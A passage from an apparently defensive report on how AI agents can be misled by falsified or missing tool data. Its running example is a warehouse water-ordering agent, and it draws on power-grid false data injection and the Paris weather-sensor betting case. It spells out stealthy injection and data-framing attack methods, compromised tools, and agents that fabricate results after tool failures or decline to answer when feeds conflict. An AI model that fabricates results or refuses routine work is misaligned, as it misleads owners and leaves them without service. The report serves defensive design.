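On data from Switzerland, changing the input temperatures by at most 4°F (about 2°C) raised the average error of the electricity forecasts from under 2% to between 9% and 13%, depending on the model and the attack. Chen and colleagues then simulated ten weeks of a small power system under forecasts that were too low. On 27% to 31% of days, the system had too little capacity running and had to cut off some customers. Forecasts that were too high wasted money on unneeded generators but caused no outages. Understating the danger therefore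 did more harm than overstating it, as in the storm and heatwave examples.

The simulated system had seven generators and no transmission lines, and the substitute model was trained on the same data as the real one, which helped the attacker. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the risk for a real grid. But the study resembles a compromised feed more closely than the attacks on GenCast do. The attacker changed a few temperatures before they reached a system that used them to make costly decisions, and each change was small enough to pass for ordinary forecast error.

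### The Paris airport sensor

In April 2026, someone may have falsified weather readings for money. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the temperature at a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris suddenly rose by 4°C and 5°C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Both spikes set the day's highest temperature there. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used these highs to settle bets on the weather in Paris.

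On the first evening, the station recorded 22°C after an afternoon that averaged 18°C, and a user who had bet on 22°C won $14,000, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. On the second evening, a user made a $21,398 profit on a $119 bet, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). An analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded that spike.

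Météo-France, the national weather service, complained to the airport police. It told DL News that it had "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor's data. People on internet forums suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed the cause.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. On 16 July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling. It also mentioned weather bets that appeared to be rigged, but at that point it still wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked".

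The case concerned betting, and no AI agent is known to have been misled. A brief spike would probably have had little effect on most agents. A reading that is 4°C too high for ten minutes raises the day's average by only 0.03°C, but it can raise the day's maximum by the full 4°C. An agent that plans around daily highs would therefore be more exposed than one that uses averages.

The case is notable for its motive. Anyone with an account could bet on the temperature in Paris, and when strangers can profit from a public reading, they have a reason to falsify it even if they have no interest in the agents and businesses that use it. Insurance Journal notes that the airport relies on readings from the same site to operate safely. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, so its bets still depend on a single device.

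## Detecting false and missing data

The second temperature spike at the Paris airport looked suspicious because no other station in the area recorded it. Most automatic checks for false data also compare the value with something else, whether a second reading, a normal range or the previous day's figure. An attacker can pass such a check by keeping the false value close to whatever it is compared with, or by falsifying that too.

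### Signatures and records of origin

A digital signature is a code computed from a message and the sender's secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, it assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The recipient can also show the signature to someone else as evidence of who signed, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*. If verification fails, the agent's software should withhold the count from the model rather than label it, because labels about a result's source or reliability made little difference in Yang and colleagues' tests of overreliance.

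A valid signature doesn't prove that a stock count is true, because an attacker who controls the stock system can make it sign a false one. The same is true of verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements such as electronic diplomas. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft web standard, states that "verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein."

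Most data sources don't sign their feeds, according to *DORA* (Chakka, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which describes a design for supplying outside data such as prices to blockchains. If a tool adds its own signature to unsigned data, that signature can only reveal changes made after the tool signed it.

Signatures can also help an owner catch an agent's own errors. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the agent writes a signed receipt for every tool call, with the time, a fingerprint of the output and the number of results. Another program then compares the agent's answer with the receipts. On 1,800 test answers, two-thirds of which contained planted errors, it caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound answers. Receipts could therefore expose much of the fabrication that follows a tool failure. But Basu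 acknowledges that a false count from a compromised tool still gets a valid receipt.

Permissions have a similar weakness. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an external checking program rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, but in 31 of 42 other trials, the system still deleted files that a valid permission covered.

Records of where data came from may be most useful after an attack. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends linking each tool call's arguments and output to whatever later used them. With such records, an owner who discovered that the sales feed was false could trace the saved estimate of "80 a day" to that feed and delete the estimate.

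An owner can also test whether a tool still behaves as it used to. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a trusted tool's answers to a set of test requests and later repeats a secret selection of them. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools changed their answers without changing their version numbers. With 32 test requests, the check accepted a substituted tool 0.6% of the time if the stored requests could reveal the change, and every time if they couldn't. The method suits tools with stable answers, such as a unit converter. It is less suited to a tool that reports the number of bottles in a warehouse, because that number changes daily and a compromised tool could answer every question about past dates correctly and falsify only today's count.

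### Range checks and bookkeeping

A range check rejects values outside fixed limits. Each morning's stock in the warehouse equals the target of 574 minus the previous four days' sales, so it averages 174 with a standard deviation of 20 × √4, or 40. Limits three standard deviations either side of the average, at 54 and 294, would reject a true count about once a year. They would stop a false count of 474 but not one of 274. Limits at two standard deviations, 94 and 254, would also stop 274 but would reject about 17 true counts a year. The attacker could still report 250 without being stopped, and the agent would order 24 units instead of 100.

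A consistency check is much stricter because it uses the day's other records. Today's count must equal yesterday's count plus receipts minus sales:

$$I_t = I_{t-1} + R_t - D_{t-1}$$

Here $I_t$ is the count after this morning's delivery, $I_{t-1}$ is the same count a day earlier, $R_t$ is the number of units received this morning, and $D_{t-1}$ is yesterday's sales. On a normal morning, 174 = 174 + 100 − 100. If an attacker adds 300 units to today's count, the left side becomes 474 and the right side stays at 174. To hide the difference, the attacker also has to forge a receipt for 300 units, because deleting yesterday's sales would account for only 100. The forged receipt creates a new discrepancy, because the agent's own records show that it ordered 100 units for that morning, not 400.

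However, the warning lasts only one day. If nobody acts on Monday's alarm, the false 474 becomes the starting count for Tuesday, and 474 + 100 − 100 is 474, so the figures match from then on. It is safer to start from the last count that a person verified, then add all receipts and subtract all sales since.

Measuring the discrepancy from the last verified count also helps against an attacker who moves slowly. Daily checks must allow for some error because of theft, breakage and misplaced pallets. If the allowance is 10 units a day, an attacker can add 10 units every day and reach 100 in ten days without triggering an alarm. The discrepancy since the last verified count would grow to 100 and stand out, although honest losses accumulate in the same way.

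The check is useless if the "count" is really a calculation. Some stock systems calculate current stock by adding receipts and subtracting sales, so their figures always balance, even when they don't match what is on the shelves.

### The same blind spot in power grids

Control centres for power grids use a much larger version of this check. They collect more meter readings than they strictly need, estimate the state of the grid from them, and look at how well the readings fit together. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, first presented in 2009, proved that an attacker can add errors of any size without disturbing the fit. Their model of the readings is

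$$z = Hx + e$$

where $z$ is the list of $m$ meter readings and $x$ is the list of $n$ unknown quantities that describe the grid. The matrix $H$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns and translates any state of the grid into the readings it should produce, and $e$ is the meters' random error. The control centre chooses the estimate $\hat{x}$ whose predicted readings, $H\hat{x}$, lie closest to the actual ones. What remains, $z - H\hat{x}$, is the residual. If its length, $\lVert z - H\hat{x}\rVert$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad.

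Suppose the attacker adds a list of false amounts, $a$, to the readings, and chooses them so that $a = Hc$. Here $c$ is the error that the attacker wants to introduce into the estimate. The estimate then moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The two $Hc$ terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before the attack, however large $c$ is. The false readings are the ones a grid in the state $\hat{x} + c$ would have produced.

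The forged receipt is an attack of this form. Let the four readings be yesterday's count, receipts, sales and today's count. The first three true values determine the fourth, so there are three unknowns:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=\begin{pmatrix}0\\300\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=Hc=\begin{pmatrix}0\\300\\0\\300\end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker adds 300 to the receipts and 300 to today's count, and the residual doesn't change.

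Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker who controls more than $m - n$ readings can always construct such an attack. In the warehouse, $m - n$ is 1, so any two of the four figures are enough. Not every pair is useful to the attacker, though, because raising the receipts and lowering yesterday's count by the same amount would go undetected but leave today's count, and therefore the order, unchanged.

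In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker usually needed to control only ten to falsify one chosen quantity. But the attacker also had to know $H$, which changes whenever a line or generator goes out of service and which power companies normally keep inside their control centres. Many meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators might notice something wrong. A warehouse has less of this protection because its $H$ is ordinary bookkeeping that anyone can work out.

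The 2011 proof uses a simplified, linear model of a grid. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extend the result to realistic alternating-current grids and to detectors that learn from data which readings belong together. They also relax the requirement that the attacker know $H$, since an attacker can learn enough from past measurements and the general laws of power flow. The false readings must still be consistent with those from untampered meters, which limits an attacker who controls only a few meters. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) warns that studies can overstate an attacker's reach by ignoring this constraint.

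A better statistical test of the same readings may not help much. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) points out that when attacker and defender both learn from the same measurements, the defender can't reliably tell an attack from normal variation. Its proposed detector therefore also uses a map of how the grid's lines connect. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) instead tries to detect machine-made readings by checking for too little random noise. That might work until attackers learn to add the noise. In weather forecasting, where the attackers' changes resembled ordinary noise, a test for extra variation caught at most about 3% of the invented events.

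### Several feeds, one source

An agent with several feeds for the same quantity can use their median, the middle value. If at most $f$ of the feeds are false, $2f + 1$ feeds are enough to keep the median between the lowest and highest true values. For example, if three feeds report 174, 176 and 274, and only the last is false, the median is 176. The average is 208, and an attacker who controls the false feed could make it as high as they liked by reporting a larger number.

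*Validity Is Not Enough* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the median lies within the range of the true values. If the median were higher than every true value, then the median and the $f$ values above it would all be false. That would make $f + 1$ false values, but only $f$ feeds are false. The same argument shows that the median can't be lower than every true value.

A blocked feed counts toward the number of faulty feeds an agent can tolerate, just as a false one does, and Chakka and colleagues treat a source that doesn't respond as faulty. If an attacker falsifies one of three stock feeds and blocks another, the agent receives only two values, 174 and 274, and neither has a majority.

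An attacker can also shift the median when honest feeds disagree. Suppose two honest services put the chance of a storm at 15% and 25%, and an attacker controls the third. The attacker can place the median anywhere between those two figures, so they can put it above or below the 20% threshold for protecting the warehouse. If the true chance also lies between them, the wrong choice costs at most $5,000 on average, much less than the $40,000 from hiding a likely storm. Zhai and colleagues measured this effect in Chainlink, the largest service that supplies prices to blockchains. Honest reports of the price of ether, a cryptocurrency, differed by up to 13.13%, and in simulations dishonest participants could move the median by up to 8.47%.

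More feeds help only if they fail separately. If each of three independent feeds is false 5% of the time, the chance that two or more are false together is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.007$$

or about 0.7%. If all three resell data from one upstream source and the errors arise there, they are all false together 5% of the time, and the median is no better than a single feed. Even a little sharing matters. If the shared source is false 1% of the time and the rest of each feed's 5% is independent, the chance is about 1.5%, twice as high as with no sharing. All these figures describe accidents. An attacker who has found a way into one feed will probably try the same method on the others.

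Weather feeds with different names can rely on the same data. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data that goes into global forecasts, according to Imgrund and colleagues, and forecasting centres in different countries use many of the same satellites. Apps and websites may also repackage a single centre's forecast, so an agent that checks three of them may get the same forecast each time. Stock feeds can be linked too. If the stock count, sales log and delivery record are tables in one database, an attacker with one stolen login can change all of them. The cash register's own log and the supplier's delivery note are better comparisons, because the attacker would have to break into other systems to alter them. To judge whether feeds are independent, an owner has to trace each one back to the instrument or person that made the first record.

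A language model may also be worse at combining feeds than a simple, fixed rule. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave agents the reports of four security tools that label network traffic as normal or as one of five types of attack. Some of the tools had been corrupted to give the same wrong label. In some tests, the agent or the fixed rule could also use an independent check, which compared the raw traffic with known examples. The tools couldn't influence this check. The table shows the share of correct answers, with refusals counted as wrong.

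| Method | No tools corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71% | 31% | 0% |
| Agent (Llama-3.1-8B) | 97% | 50% | 16% | 0% |
| Agent (Qwen2.5-7B) | 100% | 72% | 29% | 7% |
| Agent (Qwen2.5-7B) with independent check | 100% | 100% | 91% | 87% |
| Fixed rule with independent check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Independent check alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

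The last row makes the other results less impressive because the check was right every time without any help from the tools. The experiment therefore mainly shows the value of one perfect source that the attacker can't reach. When Zhang added errors to the check, the combined system made the same errors, and with at most one corrupted tool, treating the check as a fifth vote would have worked better. The models are also small and date from 2024. In the warehouse, the closest equivalent to the check is a person who counts the stock and can also miscount.

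### Old, missing and shortened data

A timestamp lets the agent calculate how old a value is. If the agent accepts only forecasts less than six hours old, it will reject a cached forecast from yesterday. The timestamp has to show when the value was measured, because a tool that stamps each reply when sending it will make old values look new. The source should also sign the time together with the value. Otherwise an attacker can put a new time on an old value, or resend Monday's signed value on Tuesday.

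Sequence numbers help an agent detect missing entries. In the earlier example of a stock list with three entries, an attacker turned a true total of 174 into 274 by removing Monday's sales. If the stock system numbers the entries 1, 2 and 3 and signs each number along with its entry, the agent receives 1 and 3 and can see that 2 is missing. But if the attacker removes the last entry instead, 1 and 2 look like a complete list, and the agent can't detect the gap until entry 4 arrives. A source can limit this delay by sending a numbered message at fixed times, even when nothing has changed, so that the agent can treat a missing message as a warning.

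An expected record count reveals that the last entry of a list is missing. If the source states that the list has three entries and the agent receives two, the agent's software can reject the result before the model adds anything up. This works even if no tool has reported an error, because the count describes the data before the loss. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, a stated number of rows would have exposed the missing half of the revenue data. This check would not have required the true total, or the error that their Monitor needed before it would act.

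A count can reveal missing data only if it was made before the data was lost. If a program drops half the rows and then counts the rest, the count will match the shortened data. Basu's receipts have this limitation because the agent's software writes them after the result arrives. A list that was shortened before then gets a valid receipt with a smaller number. Sometimes the owner knows the right number independently. A warehouse that stocks 40 products should get 40 rows in every stock report, and a weather station that reports hourly should supply 24 readings a day. Sales records are harder to check this way, since nobody knows in advance how many sales there will be.

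A record count also can't detect substitution. If an attacker replaces the sales entry with a copy of a harmless entry, the list still has three rows. The source can make this detectable by signing the whole list, so that removing or replacing any row invalidates the signature. An attacker who controls the source can still leave the row out before the source counts, numbers and signs the rest.

### False alarms, honest and deliberate

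Suppose a check catches 95% of false counts and wrongly flags 2% of true ones, and that the count is false on one morning in a thousand. The owner gets between seven and eight alarms a year, and only about one in 22 is real. After a few years of pointless recounts, the owner may well start to ignore them. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker make larger changes without being detected. Liu and colleagues describe a "generalized" version of their attack that exploits this tolerance by adding as much extra error as the control centre normally accepts.

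An attacker may also set off the alarm on purpose. *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2013) describes an attack that exploits how control centres remove bad data. When the residual is too large, the control centre removes the meter that fits worst, calculates a new estimate and repeats the test until the remaining readings agree. The attacker designs false readings that make uncompromised meters fit worst, so the control centre removes those meters and keeps readings that are consistent but false. The attacker needs only about half as many meters as for an attack that never triggers the alarm. The researchers examined 408 ways of dividing two test grids, and the condition for the attack held in all of them.

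The same trick also works on the warehouse's bookkeeping check. If the attacker raises today's count from 174 to 274, the four figures are out by 100, but the check can't show which one is wrong. Today's count may be too high, yesterday's count may be too low, the delivery record may be missing 100 units, or the sales log may list 100 units that nobody bought. If the agent resolves the mismatch by discarding the sales log, it removes the evidence against the false count.

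Attackers can also exploit a strict freshness check. If the agent rejects any count more than ten minutes old, an attacker who can delay network traffic by ten minutes can make it reject every true count. If the agent then switches to a backup feed that the attacker controls, the attacker can supply false counts without breaking into the main feed.

Language models can also overreact to alarms. When one of the four tools in Zhang's experiment was wrong, the agents seldom adopted its answer, but they often declined to answer at all. Qwen2.5-7B declined in 1% of cases when the wrong tool reported 50% confidence and in 13% when it reported 99%. A larger model from the same family declined more often. Llama-3.1-8B also declined in 63% of 300 cases where uncorrupted tools happened to disagree, although a simple statistical rule got at least 99% of those cases right. If the water agent likewise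 placed no order whenever its feeds conflicted, an attacker who controlled one of the four feeds could stop the order even if the agent didn't believe the false data.

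## Acting safely on doubtful data

Checks won't catch every false count, and some true counts will never arrive. The owner can limit the harm by deciding in advance what the agent does without good data and how much it may do without a person's approval. In the warehouse, 300 false units lead to a shortage of 226 units. Limits on orders can cut that shortage to 86, even if nobody responds to the attack for a week. The same limits also hold back a correct order when demand for water suddenly rises.

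### Tools that report failure

A tool that can't get all the data should return an error with no figures in it. The agents tested by Kaynar and colleagues made things up far less often after a clear refusal than after half a table. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* also found that agents reported a failure honestly if the tool's reply stated it. None of the nine prompts it audited included instructions for handling a failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut dishonest answers about tenfold, and the same sentence worked in three other agent frameworks. The sentence also makes the agent put a marker in its answer that ordinary software can search for, so the software could switch to a fallback without waiting for a person.

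Many tools don't report their failures. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent a live business-data service four versions of one search for vice-presidents at companies of a certain size. The correct version found 28,417 records. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" found none, and using a hyphen instead of a comma in the size range found 160,884, the same number as leaving the range out. All four replies reported success. If an agent misspelled a product code, a stock tool with this fault could return zero bottles, and the agent would then order 274 units instead of 100.

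The wording of an error message also affects whether an agent can tell missing data from an outage. Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* recommends short, structured error messages, but its code for a health-data tool reports that it found no data for the date whether the record doesn't exist or the server is down. An inventory agent might take "no stock found" to mean empty shelves, but it would be unlikely to draw that conclusion from "stock system unavailable, last count Monday 7 a.m."

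Some tools can't be relied on to report missing data. A search tool can't detect which documents are missing from its index, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out, and a compromised tool can falsely report success. Rejecting incomplete data also discards the valid data in it. If one row is missing from a stock report on 40 products, the tool should mark that product as unavailable and return the other 39 counts. Otherwise an attacker could keep the agent from getting any of the counts by deleting one row.

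### A fallback for each feed

Without a fallback, an agent may answer from memory. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), this worked well for unit conversions and questions about well-known conferences, but it can't work for this morning's stock, which isn't in any model's training data.

*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a fallback as another route that still moves the task forward. In one of its examples, an agent registers emergency patients. If the registration system fails, taking the patient's name by voice and storing the details locally counts as a fallback, but reassuring the patient or passing the problem to a person does not. By this definition, a water agent that only sends the manager an alert has no fallback.

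AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* advises designing a fallback for each of an agent's capabilities. When a tool fails, the agent should try an equivalent tool, then a reduced service, then a person. It should also tell users when quality has dropped. For the warehouse, the owner might choose these:

| Feed | Fallback | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stock count | Last good count, plus deliveries, minus 100 units a day | Typical error of 20 units after one day, 40 after four |
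| Shipments | The agent's own record of its orders | Misses real losses and cancellations |
| Weather, for demand | Assume heat in summer and normal demand otherwise | About 150 surplus units in a cool summer week |
| Weather, for storms | A person checks another forecasting service | Someone has to be available before the storm |

The owner also has to decide when the agent should stop using a feed. AWS suggests automatic cutoffs, for example after five timeouts in a row, followed by a retry every 30 seconds. This stops the agent from wasting time on a dead service. But an attacker who can block five requests in a row can push the agent onto its fallback, and keep it there by blocking one retry every 30 seconds. So the fallback has to be good enough to run on for days, and it mustn't depend on anything the same attacker controls.

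### Limits on orders

Suppose software outside the language model allows orders of 40 to 200 units a day, and 540 to 860 units over any seven days. If the agent's order falls outside either range, the software sends the nearest permitted order and refers the difference to a person. The daily limits restrict the size of any one mistake, and the weekly limits restrict how fast mistakes can add up.

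The limits would interrupt the agent only once or twice a year, because ordinary orders stay close to 100.

The table shows what happens in the first week if nobody answers the software's questions. As before, customers otherwise take exactly 100 units a day.

| Situation | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Feed shows 300 false units every day | Warehouse owes customers 226 units | Warehouse owes customers 86 units |
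| Feed hides all shipments every day | 1,374 units in stock by the second Monday | 334 units |
| Customers really take 300 extra units on Sunday | Agent orders 400 on Monday and is back on target | Agent stays 140 units below target for most of the week |

With 300 false units, the agent's proposed order is zero. The software instead orders 40, 40 and 60 units, then 100 a day, which is 160 too few over the week. The shortage at closing is 500 − (574 − 160), or 86 units. The software sends its query on Monday morning, four days before stock would run out. If someone counts the stock on Tuesday before the next order, orders are only 60 units short, which the safety stock of 74 covers on an average day.

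When the shipments are hidden, the agent tries to order 400 units on Monday. The software sends 200, then 160 on Tuesday and 100 each day after that, so the surplus is 160 units instead of 1,200.

The surge in the last row produces the same request for 400 units, and the software treats it the same way. A person who knows there was a festival on Sunday can approve the full order in a minute. If nobody answers, the limits cause harm. A long heatwave is worse, because customers take 910 units a week, more than the weekly maximum. The owner could let the limits rise in hot weather, but if the software takes the temperature from the weather feed, an attacker who forges a heatwave also loosens the limits.

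Small falsehoods still get through. If the feed shows 60 false units, the agent orders 40, which the software permits. After that it orders normally, but its stock stays 60 units short, and the risk of running out rises from 5% to about 38% until someone counts the shelves. A weekly count would end the shortage and, together with the weekly limits, would prevent the attacker from ever hiding a shortfall of much more than 160 units.

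### Limits on time and spending

An agent also needs to stop waiting for a feed in time to place its order. The software library in Velida's example allows each request 10 seconds per attempt and 30 seconds in total. That would stop a tool that stalls, but not the tools built by Zhou and colleagues, which responded promptly and kept prompting the agent to make another call. The limit has to cover everything the agent does with a feed to stop those tools too.

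If the water agent starts at 7:50 and allows two minutes for each of its three feeds, it has four minutes left to order by 8 a.m. If the stock tool uses up its two minutes, the agent has to estimate the stock but can still read the forecast. A separate spending allowance for each feed similarly prevents one padded feed from consuming the whole morning's budget. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* summarises similar advice from OWASP, which recommends hard spending caps and limits on loops and on how many further tasks an agent can start. The drawback is that a legitimate feed sometimes needs four minutes, and the agent then works from an unnecessary estimate.

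### Approval and cancellation

Fixed limits should determine when an agent asks for approval, whatever the agent believes. An agent that receives a false stock count of 274, for example, concludes that the warehouse is well stocked and has no reason to ask.

The approver also needs a source of information other than the agent. If a manager asks why there is no order and the agent replies that the shelves are full, the agent is only repeating data from the false feed. The manager could look at the shelves to see whether they are full. Approving every order this way would mean 365 checks a year, and the manager would probably soon stop looking. One or two checks a year is realistic, with a few more for expensive steps such as the $20,000 of flood preparations.

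AWS recommends "compensating transactions", which reverse the effect of an earlier action. Suppose the supplier accepts cancellations until the next morning. If the shipment feed omits 300 units on Monday and lists them again on Tuesday, the agent can cancel 300 of the 400 units it ordered. Cancelling can't make up for a missed order, though. If the agent ordered nothing on Monday, only an express delivery can fill the shelves on Friday.

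An attacker can also exploit the ability to cancel. False units in the stock count could make the agent cancel Sunday's order as well as skip Monday's, so the shelves would run short on Thursday instead of Friday. Cancellations should therefore count towards the same limits as orders. The supplier may also charge for the option to cancel, and the owner would pay for it even on normal days.

### When stopping does harm

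Stopping is one of the worst ways for the water agent to respond to missing data, even though it looks cautious. If the agent halts whenever it lacks a count, an attacker can shut it down by blocking one message each morning. By Friday evening the warehouse has 26 units of unfilled orders, and the backlog grows by 100 a day. If the agent instead estimates its stock and orders as usual, its risk of running short after four days without a count is 11%, up from 5%.

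Carrying on silently is also a mistake, because then nobody repairs the feed. Under the test by Liu and colleagues for when agents should decline a task, an agent can work around a broken tool and still pass if it clearly labels the parts of its result that can't be verified. It fails if it presents the result as complete. For example, a water agent could order 100 units and report that it had estimated the stock because the feed was down.

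Whether an agent should act on doubtful data depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. An extra pallet of water sells within days, so the agent should keep ordering. A payment to an unfamiliar bank account may be impossible to recover, so the agent should stop and ask before sending it. For equipment, the owner has to define what stopping means. If an agent that controls a chemical reactor loses its temperature readings and does nothing, the heater may stay on. A separate safety device that shuts the heater off would be a better fallback than leaving the heater at its last setting or letting the agent guess a new one.

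### What information-flow controls guarantee

Information-flow controls label each piece of data with its origin and sensitivity, carry the labels along as the agent uses the data, and block tool calls that break the rules for those labels. They can guarantee, for example, that a password the agent reads while fixing a program doesn't end up in an email. In the warehouse, they could stop a driver's note from setting the order quantity, or keep the supplier's prices from reaching a competitor.

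They can't distinguish a true count from a false one, because the stock system is an approved source for the order quantity and a count of 274 carries the same label as a count of 174.

CaMeL, a prominent system of this kind, also assumes that tools behave as described. Qu and colleagues therefore propose also requiring tool integrity, which limits each tool to its documented behaviour. Their examples of violations are tools with hidden side effects, such as an image tool that steals the user's login keys. Blocking side effects would not stop a stock tool that only returns the wrong number.

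Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, use records of origin differently. Their system learns from earlier runs what an agent's legitimate actions look like, then checks each new action in up to three stages:

1. A classifier looks at the sequence of tool calls and at the source of each value in the proposed action. It allows the action, blocks it or calls it ambiguous.
2. For ambiguous actions, a program checks sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, against a list from past legitimate runs. It allows known values from trusted sources.
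3. A language model judges whatever remains by comparing the action with the user's request.

On 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents, the best version blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of normal runs. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. The system did somewhat worse for the shopping and coding agents, whose normal work often relies on values from untrusted content.

These attacks were instruction injections. Sequeira and colleagues assume that the tools' code is trustworthy and that retrieved content reaches the agent without tampering, so their tests don't cover an altered stock count. An altered count would probably pass all three stages. If the count is too high and the agent orders nothing, the system has no action to check. If hidden shipments lead the agent to order 400 units, the order goes to the usual supplier after the usual readings, and only the quantity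 is odd. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in that their system won't reliably stop a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number.

Such systems are still a good place to enforce order limits. Qu and colleagues describe one, Progent, in which the owner writes rules for each tool's arguments and the software applies them without involving the model. A rule such as "at most 200 units" therefore applies no matter what false data the model receives.

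### Official guidance

In 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and starting with limited access. It also suggests considering whether a simpler solution would do, or whether the task is needed at all. An agent that can order 200 units of water is a reasonable candidate by the guidance's criteria of impact, likelihood and reversibility, and a much stronger one than an agent that can order any amount or spend $20,000 on flood preparations.

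For third-party tools, the agencies recommend trusted sources, a register of components, and a list of approved tools and versions that the owner regularly verifies. In their example, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems and email, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. An approved list would help against tools that change after installation, but less against tools on someone else's server, because their answers can change while their version numbers stay the same.

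For resilience, the guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. It also recommends "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps working in part when some functions fail. The guidance doesn't set a priority between the two, and they conflict when a stock count is blocked, because the agent would stop under the first and keep working under the second. The agencies also recommend rate limits, approval for high-impact actions under rules set by the designers, and a way to return to an earlier version of the agent, although restoring an old version doesn't recall orders the agent has already sent.

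OWASP covers many of the same risks in two lists. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce the list for agents, whose entries have codes beginning with ASI. The other covers language-model applications in general, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order of its 2026 edition. These entries bear most directly on the warehouse:

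| OWASP entry | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) | A stock tool turns malicious after an update |
| Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | The agent saves a false demand estimate of 80 units a day |
| Cascading failures (ASI08) | A false count cancels an order, and the supplier cuts production |
| Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) | A manager approves 400 units because the agent's explanation is convincing |
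| Excessive agency (third on the 2026 list) | The agent may order any quantity without approval |
| Unbounded consumption (sixth on the 2026 list) | A padded tool result uses up the morning's budget |

None of the entries is specifically about false values from a working feed. The entry on cascading failures comes closest, since Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention false signals that spread through automated systems. But the design advice for that entry, as Velida quotes it, is to assume "availability failure" of the model, its components and outside sources. That doesn't cover a feed that stays available but returns 274 every morning.

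### Which measures researchers have tested

The evidence is best for clear error messages, which several experiments have compared with silent failures. Researchers have also tested automatic fallbacks, though not under attack. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot with 40 tax cases, forced timeouts in agents that work out value-added tax. A substitute took over successfully in 96.5% to 100% of runs, depending on how the researchers divided the work. In three of the four arrangements, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of its normal level. In the fourth, token use rose by almost 22,000 and accuracy by 16 points, so the substitute seems to have been better than the part it replaced.

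The evidence for limiting actions is weaker. Limits stopped every attack in the branch-steering tests, and spending caps reduced erratic ordering in the beer game, where there was no attacker. But none of these experiments tested order limits, human approval or cancellation against a false stock feed, so the warehouse figures above are calculated, not measured.

The six agencies give no test results for their recommendations. They warn that current evaluations of agents can miss critical problems and make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Owners can run some tests themselves. AWS advises deliberately causing failures in a test copy of the system every three months. These exercises could include false data as well as outages. For example, the owner could add 100 units to the test copy's stock count and see how much the agent orders, whether any limit stops it, and how long it takes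 someone to notice.
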